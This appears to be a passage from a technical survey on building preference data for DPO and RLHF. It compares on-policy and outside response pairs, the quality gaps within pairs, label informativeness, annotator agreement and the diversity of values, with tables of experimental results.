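In another experiment, which tests the matching argument more directly, Li and Khashabi kept between 10% and 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs. They compared four selection rules, which favoured pairs with the highest total log-probability under the SFT model, the highest total reward, a large reward gap, or dissimilar responses. Choosing by total reward gave the best model at every size except 50%. When a developer must use outside responses, their quality therefore seems to matter more than how likely they are under the SFT model. However, total log-probability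 favours short responses, so a length-adjusted measure of match might have done better.

### Whether the chosen response must be good

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also rank quality as most important, particularly the quality of the chosen response. They report that DPO improved consistently when they improved the chosen responses and left the rejected ones unchanged. Changing only the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. When they held the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses constant, better pairs gave better results.

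Their theory supposes that one source $\pi_w$ supplies the chosen responses and another source $\pi_l$ independently supplies the rejected ones. Given two responses, the odds that the first is the chosen one are then

$$\frac{\pi_w(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_w(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_l(y_1\mid x)}$$

DPO fits these odds with its implicit reward, so it learns $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward, and its best policy is

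$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$. DPO then only imitates the source of the chosen responses, as SFT would. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that a policy can hardly become much better than its chosen responses.

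But the same formula allows a policy to do that when the rejected responses are worse than its own. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the model gives good ones 60% of the time. The table applies the formula at $\beta = 1$ to invented sources.

| Good answers from the chosen source | Good answers from the rejected source | Good answers from the model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 80% |
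| 60% | 20% | 90% |
| 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 70% |

In the first row, both sources are worse than the model, which still improves from 60% to 80%. SFT on the chosen responses would pull it down towards 40%. Improving the chosen source or worsening the rejected one can help equally, as the next two rows show. The last row has by far the best chosen responses but the smallest gain, because the rejected ones are nearly as good.

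Pan and colleagues' claim about rejected responses applies when two sources of rejected responses differ only in which bad answers they give, and the chosen source never gives those answers. Swapping one source for the other then hardly affects the good answers. The claim doesn't cover making all the rejected responses better or worse.

### Pairs from weaker models

The first row of that table resembles a result in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which trained the Tulu 3 8B SFT model on preference pairs from two small Qwen models. The model averaged 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with Tulu 3's own preference data, for which much larger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them.

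A simple experiment isolates the effect. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer on a set of prompts. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, although both responses had fewer headings than the model's usual answer. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learnt the direction of the difference between the paired responses and greatly exaggerated it.

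The gap in quality mattered for ordinary responses too. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* formed 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always treating the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. The Tulu model's results improved as the gap between the two ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Below that point, widening the gap improved results more than using better responses did.

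Two of the 21 datasets made the Tulu model worse, although the formula predicts a small gain for them. They paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with responses from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, so both responses were strong and the gap between them was small. During training, both responses became less likely, as in likelihood displacement, and the paper suggests that this suppressed behaviour that was better than the Tulu model's own.

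*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same problem. The team first tried to improve OLMo 2's preference data by using better models to write the responses, but gained nothing. They suspected that the responses had become all too good to contrast with one another. When they deliberately made the rejected responses worse, GPT-judged pairs clearly outperformed the OLMo 2 data. Pairs labelled by model size improved different skills from GPT-judged ones, so the team combined the two.

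These results show that a large, consistent difference in quality between paired responses can make up for a poor match. Neither project compared its outside pairs with labelled pairs sampled from the model being trained, so the results don't show that outside pairs are better than matched ones.

### When the quality difference is not what the model learns

Pairs from two fixed models have a weakness that Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe. If the larger model always supplies the chosen response, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Let $p_w$ be how often the larger model's responses have some feature, such as bold text, and $p_l$ how often the smaller model's do. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen response with accuracy

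$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_w - p_l\right|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone identifies the larger model's response in a pair with 80% accuracy, counting random guesses when both or neither use it. Adding more pairs from the same two models won't reduce that accuracy.

Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an OLMo 2 preference dataset but replaced the responses with pairs from two models at a time. The original dataset, built using many models and a judge, raised OLMo 2 1B SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The two-model pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response from the 4B model was longer than the rejected one from the 0.6B model 82% of the time. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias and still trained poorly, but on maths problems their chosen and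 rejected responses could be told apart fairly well by formatting alone.

Curci and colleagues then used nine models instead of two, still without a judge. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma2-2B-IT and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for Mistral 7B Instruct. All four remained well below the gains from the original data. The researchers didn't remove the suspect features to see whether training improved.

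Their results are hard to reconcile with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Qwen preference pairs also improved OLMo 2 7B SFT. The pairs raised the model's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, while the OLMo 2 preference data raised it to 54.8. The two studies used different generators, benchmarks and sizes of trained model, and any of these differences might explain the conflict.

Matched pairs avoid this shortcut. If both responses come from the same SFT model, the generator's identity can't introduce a bias, and $p_w$ and $p_l$ are equal until the labeller chooses between the responses. The labeller can still introduce a bias, for example by favouring bold text.

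### The conditions behind the conflicting results

The model's starting quality affects which source is better, but a benchmark score doesn't measure that quality well enough to predict which. The Tulu 3 SFT model and Zephyr started at similar win rates on AlpacaEval 2, 8.52% and 8.12%. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's pairs as from its own, while the Tulu model gained slightly more from its own in Li and Khashabi's experiments. The boundary score might have distinguished them, since it compares the model's responses directly with those from the other source.

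The quality of those alternatives also affects the result. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and its responses come from 17 models ranging from GPT-4 to Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B. A newer model can beat many of them, as Llama 3 did. If a developer replaced those responses with ones from a current frontier model, Llama 3's boundary score would probably fall, possibly below 0.5, even though Llama 3 hadn't changed. The pairs would still need a clear difference in quality, given what happened with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

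Reliable labels may matter more for matched pairs, because two samples from one model are often close in quality and a poor labeller can easily misrank them. With UltraFeedback's own pairs, DPO raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 Instruct model by 3.1 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment, 3.5 in Li and Khashabi's and 2.2 in the WPO experiments. The gains from matched (on-policy) pairs varied much more, at 9.5 points in Sun and colleagues' experiment and 2.9 in Li and Khashabi's.

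The KL penalty might explain that difference, because Sun and colleagues used a much weaker one ($\beta = 0.01$) than Li and Khashabi ($\beta = 0.1$). Better labels don't explain it, since the smaller gain came with the much larger labeller.

The task determines how easily a developer can get reliable labels. A program can check a maths answer but can't settle which of two poems is better. But correctness may not be the main thing a model learns from a pair of maths responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of responses from the smaller Nemotron-4B, in every combination of right and wrong answers. Training the model to prefer right answers to wrong ones gave a score of 57.26%, and training it to prefer wrong answers to right ones gave 56.63%.

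Li and Khashabi recommend on-policy pairs for hard tasks with checkable answers and few good outside responses. When there are many good outside responses, they suggest using those to save the compute needed for sampling.

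## What matching costs in diversity of preference signal

When the SFT model writes every response in the preference data, annotators can choose only among the kinds of answer it already gives. If the model never offers religious comfort to a grieving user, the labels can't reflect that some people would have preferred it. How much this matters depends on the task and the kind of diversity the developer needs.

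### Candidates, prompts and annotators

Matching tends to reduce candidate diversity, which is how much the responses to one prompt differ from one another. UltraFeedback takes the responses to each prompt from four of its 17 models (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *More is Less*), whereas a fully matched dataset takes them all from one. The loss varies between prompts. A model's answers to a hard maths problem may be split between right and wrong, while its answers to an open question may all make the same point in slightly different words.

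Matching the responses does not reduce prompt diversity, which is the range of requests in the dataset. The SFT model can answer any prompt, so a developer can collect prompts as widely as they like. The range narrows only if the developer also reuses the SFT prompts, which the Tulu 3 results gave little reason to do.

The third kind is the diversity of the annotators and their values. Matching can hide differences between annotators, even though it doesn't change whom a developer hires. A religious annotator and a secular one may well give the same label if both responses are secular.

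Differences in meaning are the most important kind of diversity among candidate responses, but they are hard to measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of responses were. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning. A developer can therefore check fairly reliably whether two responses look different, but not whether they express different views.

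### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose the reward is a weight $w$ times a single feature, and one response has $d$ more of that feature than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer it with probability $p = \sigma(wd)$. Let $h$ be 1 if an annotator prefers it and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to $w$ is $(h-p)\,d$, and the average of its square over the two possible labels is

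$$I = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

This is the Fisher information. With many labels, the variance of the estimated weight is about 1 divided by the total information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the Fisher information for many features and uses it to choose which pairs to label.

The table applies the formula to three invented differences with $w = 1$. The arithmetic is not from Shen and colleagues. The last column is the probability that two independent annotators agree, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

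| Difference | Better response wins | Information per label | Standard error of the weight after 1,000 labels | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.0099 | 0.32 | 50.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.05 | 79% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 0.08 | 98.7% |

One pair of responses with a reward difference of 2 provides about as much information as 42 pairs with a difference of 0.2. Information peaks at a difference of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and then falls because the label becomes too predictable. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with very large differences to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

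The label on the closest pair is the hardest to predict but carries the least information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes these two properties and shows that the information in a label grows with the square of the annotator's attention, so an annotator who is half as attentive supplies about a quarter as much information from a close pair.

With several features, a pair can be close in total reward and still be very informative. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have a weight of 1, and one response is 3 units more accurate while the other is 3 units clearer. Each is preferred half the time. If one weight is already known, the label provides $0.25 \times 9 = 2.25$ units of information about the other, five times the most that a pair differing in one feature can provide. Two samples from the same model may seldom have such large, opposing differences, so matching can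 reduce the information collected even when the developer looks for pairs of equal quality.

### When distant pairs are useful for the policy

The table assumes that the same weight applies to all three pairs. A distant pair helps estimate the reward for the policy's own responses only if one reward function fits both. Otherwise, a precise estimate can still be wrong for those responses, as happened with the earlier reward model that scored summaries by length.

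With the same invented numbers and 1,000 labels, pairs that differ by 2 give a smaller root mean squared error than pairs that differ by 0.2 if their weight is within 0.31 of the one that suits the policy. With 100,000 labels, it has to be within 0.031. Matching therefore reduces accuracy most when labels are scarce. These figures exaggerate the loss for prompts on which the model's own responses vary a lot.

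Uneven annotator attention can also keep a reward model from generalizing. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that if annotators attend more closely to some comparisons than others, the reward that Bradley–Terry fits depends on which pairs the developer collected, even with unlimited labels.

There is also a theoretical case against very unequal pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a bound on the error in a pair's estimated reward gap that grows roughly in proportion to $1/(p(1-p))$. That factor is about 4 for the closest pair in the table and 150 for the most distant.

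Developers can recover some information by choosing which of a model's responses to compare. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal selection, which picks the batch of pairs whose information matrix has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if the paired responses never differ in some feature, so this rule favours batches with differences in every feature. Because of the $p(1-p)$ factor, it also tends to avoid pairs in which one response is almost certain to be preferred.

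Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which response pairs to label, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, three language models and ten responses to each training prompt. A gold reward model supplied the labels. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules ranked responses more accurately for the same number of labels, and varied less between runs, than those trained on the closest or most distant pairs. The study evaluated the reward models on ranking and best-of-500 selection but didn't test the effect on a trained policy.

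Labelling was generally more efficient when annotators could compare responses to different prompts. The two responses in such a comparison can differ widely even when both come from the same model. These comparisons suit a separate reward model better than ordinary DPO, because DPO's prompt term cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

### How well annotators agree on similar responses

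Studies of human agreement mostly support the prediction that close pairs have noisy labels. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which examines how people and models evaluate long answers, found substantially higher agreement for three systems of clearly different quality than for systems close in quality.

The same person can also judge the same pair differently at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged pairs after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Their "slightly better" labels were so inconsistent that the study used only the "much better" ones to test reward models.

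An older result suggests that labelling gets harder as models improve. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time, agreeing most often on the worst responses and least often on the best. A good SFT model may therefore produce mostly the kind of response people disagree on.

These studies varied the quality of the responses rather than their source, so they support the concern about matched pairs only indirectly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreement between annotators to ambiguous prompts, formatting, personal taste and different views about when a model should refuse, so disagreement isn't always error. A developer who discards every disputed pair also discards evidence of what different people want.

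### Keeping only the pairs with large differences

The reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in a preference dataset can vary widely across pairs or be mostly large. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for large, consistent gaps. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to estimate the gap in each pair, and trained a second reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then ran PPO on three models trained with SFT on Alpaca, and repeated the test with DPO on one of them.

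GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The table gives the percentage of each model's responses that GPT-4 preferred and, for filtered data, the share of pairs kept.

| Model and method | SFT | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 (40% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 (60% kept) |
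| Mistral 7B, PPO | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 (50% kept) |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 53.1 | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 (60% kept) |

Filtering raised win rates by 5 to 11 points over the full dataset. Lin and colleagues chose the best subset size after seeing these win rates, which biases the last two columns upward, but the filtered sets also beat random sets of the same size at nearly every size they tried.

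They report that performance dropped when they filtered too far, and suggest that the reward model had learnt an oversimplified preference. They put the best share at 50% to 60%, although OpenLLaMA did best at 40%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns that obviously bad rejected responses may teach coarse preferences about refusals or format but not subtle ones about truthfulness.

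Some of the gain probably came from removing bad labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the dataset's labels less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest.

The theory behind the filter is less convincing than the experiments. It measures how far the loss with one label per pair is from the loss with the true probabilities. For a single pair with reward gap $\Delta$, the squared difference is $(1-p)^2\Delta^2$ when the reward model is accurate. This is 0.008, 0.057 and 0.001 at gaps of 0.2, 2 and 5, so by this measure a gap of 0.2 is better than a gap of 2. Lin and colleagues conclude that larger gaps are better by treating the second factor as though it didn't grow with the gap.

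Their results concern the size of the gap, not the source of the responses. The models they trained had written none of the pairs, filtered or unfiltered. A developer could apply the same filter to matched data, but would have to generate more pairs to replace the ones the filter removes.

### Responses too alike to reveal people's values

A large gap in quality can make a label reliable without revealing anything about the annotator's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether current models' responses vary enough to reveal those values. The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values.

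The analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

People's preferences varied widely within every country, but in English, 21 language models gave almost exclusively secular-rational and self-expression responses, which aligned with only 41% of people's preference scores. On average, a set of four samples from one model included a traditional response 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time.

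If every prompt had the same rate, finding at least one traditional response in 15% of sets of four would mean that about 4% of individual samples were traditional. Only 7.6% of pairs would then contrast a traditional response with another kind, so a developer would have to label about 13,000 pairs to get 1,000 such contrasts. Hiring more varied annotators wouldn't change that proportion.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt a single model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, without naming the values. This raised the share of sets containing a traditional response to 60% and the share containing a survival response to 53%.

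They then tested whether Llama 3.3 70B Instruct could learn each of the four values from each of three sets of candidate responses to PRISM prompts: the model's own ordinary samples, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the model's negatively correlated samples. A judge based on GPT-4o chose the response closer to the target value in each pair. The researchers ran SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO.

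The table shows how often the same judge found the trained model's response closer to the target value than the original model's. A score of 50% means no change.

| Target value | Own ordinary samples | 21 models' responses | Own negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
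| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

The first column is the fully matched case, and it barely moved the model towards two of the values. Using 21 models helped by only 1 to 3 points, because they had similar defaults. Negatively correlated sampling helped by 13 to 32 points. The model being trained generated these responses, but with an added instruction, so it might rarely give them in response to the original prompt alone. The large gain therefore came from using responses that matched the model's usual output less closely, while keeping the same generator.

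The judge followed one value consistently, unlike a group of real annotators. The experiment shows that DPO can learn a value from these candidates, but not that the resulting model would serve people who disagree. Because the same judge was used for training and evaluation, a model that learned the judge's mistakes would be scored as correct. GRPO also did better with negatively correlated sampling, but those results are harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues often had to use stronger KL penalties with the other two sets to prevent collapse. At weaker penalties, models trained on the 21 models' responses answered "no" to almost every statement.

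Community Alignment, a public dataset collected with this sampling method, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers separate differences between people from differences between prompts.

Varied candidates and annotators aren't enough to preserve diverse preferences if training pools all the labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. Bradley–Terry turns this into a reward gap of 0.41. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A 98% of the time. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites earlier work showing that KL-regularised preference learning can amplify dominant preferences in this way.

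### Diversity after training on the model's own responses

Repeated on-policy sampling can worsen this narrowing, because as the policy's responses become more alike, so do the candidates for the next round. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that avoids this without using responses from outside the policy.

The method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses from the model and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO commonly pairs the best response with the worst, while DivPO forms a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, then chooses the most unusual response from the first and rejects the most typical one from the second. Unusual can mean improbable under the model, made up of rare words, or unlike the others according to a judge. A threshold sets how far below the top score a chosen response can fall.

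In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was prompted to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. More than 10% of these people were called Astrid. The table shows the number of distinct values as a percentage of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. Offline training used responses sampled beforehand, while online training used responses sampled from the current policy throughout.

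| Method | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, based on word frequency | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| DivPO, based on probability | 45.7% | 46.3% |

The untrained model's score of 24.1% isn't comparable with the rest, because only 45.5% of its 10,000 outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains proportionally fewer repeats. Sample size alone could explain the fall to 20.4% after offline DPO, but not the fall to 8.5% after online DPO, since that model produced fewer distinct values than the untrained model despite having twice as many valid outputs.

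On-policy data can therefore reduce or increase output diversity, depending on how the developer forms the pairs. DivPO's quality scores stayed close to DPO's in this experiment. In a second experiment, where models listed five keywords for a story, DivPO's outputs with a 30% threshold were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower on quality.

All the valid outputs in the first experiment had the same reward, so only their rarity determined which was chosen. The added diversity therefore does not come from people's preferences. Choosing by rarity suits tasks where the developer knows that variety is good, but it can't reveal an unusual preference that no response in the pool satisfies.

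### Compromises between matched and varied responses

Raising the sampling temperature is the easiest way to vary a model's responses, but it has done worse than ordinary on-policy sampling. It slightly lowered the win rate in Li and Khashabi's comparison. Lanchantin and colleagues found that it sharply reduced quality in the invented-person task. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and found no steady increase in the range of values the responses expressed; a model can word an answer in many ways without changing the view in it.

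Sampling from several checkpoints of one model keeps the responses closer to the policy. Wolf and colleagues partly tested this approach in an experiment with iterated RLHF, where a reward model trained on pairs from all four rounds withstood more optimisation than one trained on the SFT model's pairs alone. Checkpoints seem unlikely to add much variety in values, given how little 21 separate models added.

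Wang and colleagues directly compared data from pools of models with fully matched data. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the responses came from. In three versions, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from the trained model's own samples, from six models including the trained one, or from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger open models. A fourth version always treated GPT-4o's response as chosen and the trained model's own as rejected.

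The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that produced a fully harmful response, as judged by GPT-4o. Lower is better.

| Model trained | Own samples | Six models | 11 models | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 39 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 52 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27 | 45 | 30 | 66 |
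| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 | 40 | 39 | 66 |

Fully matched pairs gave the lowest rate for every model, though some differences are small enough to be noise with 100 requests. The advantage also depends on the measure. On a keyword test that looks for refusal phrases, the 11-model pool did as well as the model's own samples for Llama 3.1 and better for the other five models.

The version with GPT-4o's responses did much worse, even when GPT-4o was the judge. Its training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learnt superficial differences between the two sources. In a similar dataset that used human-chosen responses, matching the average lengths, cleaning up the formatting or equalising relevance didn't solve the problem. Across all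 their datasets, safety was best when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well, since very similar pairs gave too weak a signal.

Choosing between a model's own samples and either pool made almost no difference on general tasks. Average scores on five benchmarks were within 0.01 of each other for every model, although the paper's abstract claims an advantage for data from several models. The benchmarks mainly test knowledge and commonsense reasoning, so a model's writing could easily change without affecting its scores.

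Mixing matched and outside responses has given the best general quality. Li and Khashabi's equal mixture beat fully matched data for both models they trained. A reward model labelled their pairs, so the outside response didn't always win, which matters for avoiding the shortcut in Wang and colleagues' GPT-4o pairs. Li and Khashabi measured general quality, so their result doesn't establish that a mixture would be as safe as matched data.

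Compared with ordinary sampling, prompting one model for varied answers lowered win rates in Li and Khashabi's comparison but greatly improved how well Zhang and colleagues' models learnt particular values. The different measures can explain this, since an answer written to express a less common value may score worse on average with a general judge and still be what some people want. A developer could reserve this kind of sampling for prompts on which people's values are likely to differ, and include some ordinary samples among the candidates. Community Alignment includes an ordinary sample at the start of each conversation, where annotators choose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response from Llama.
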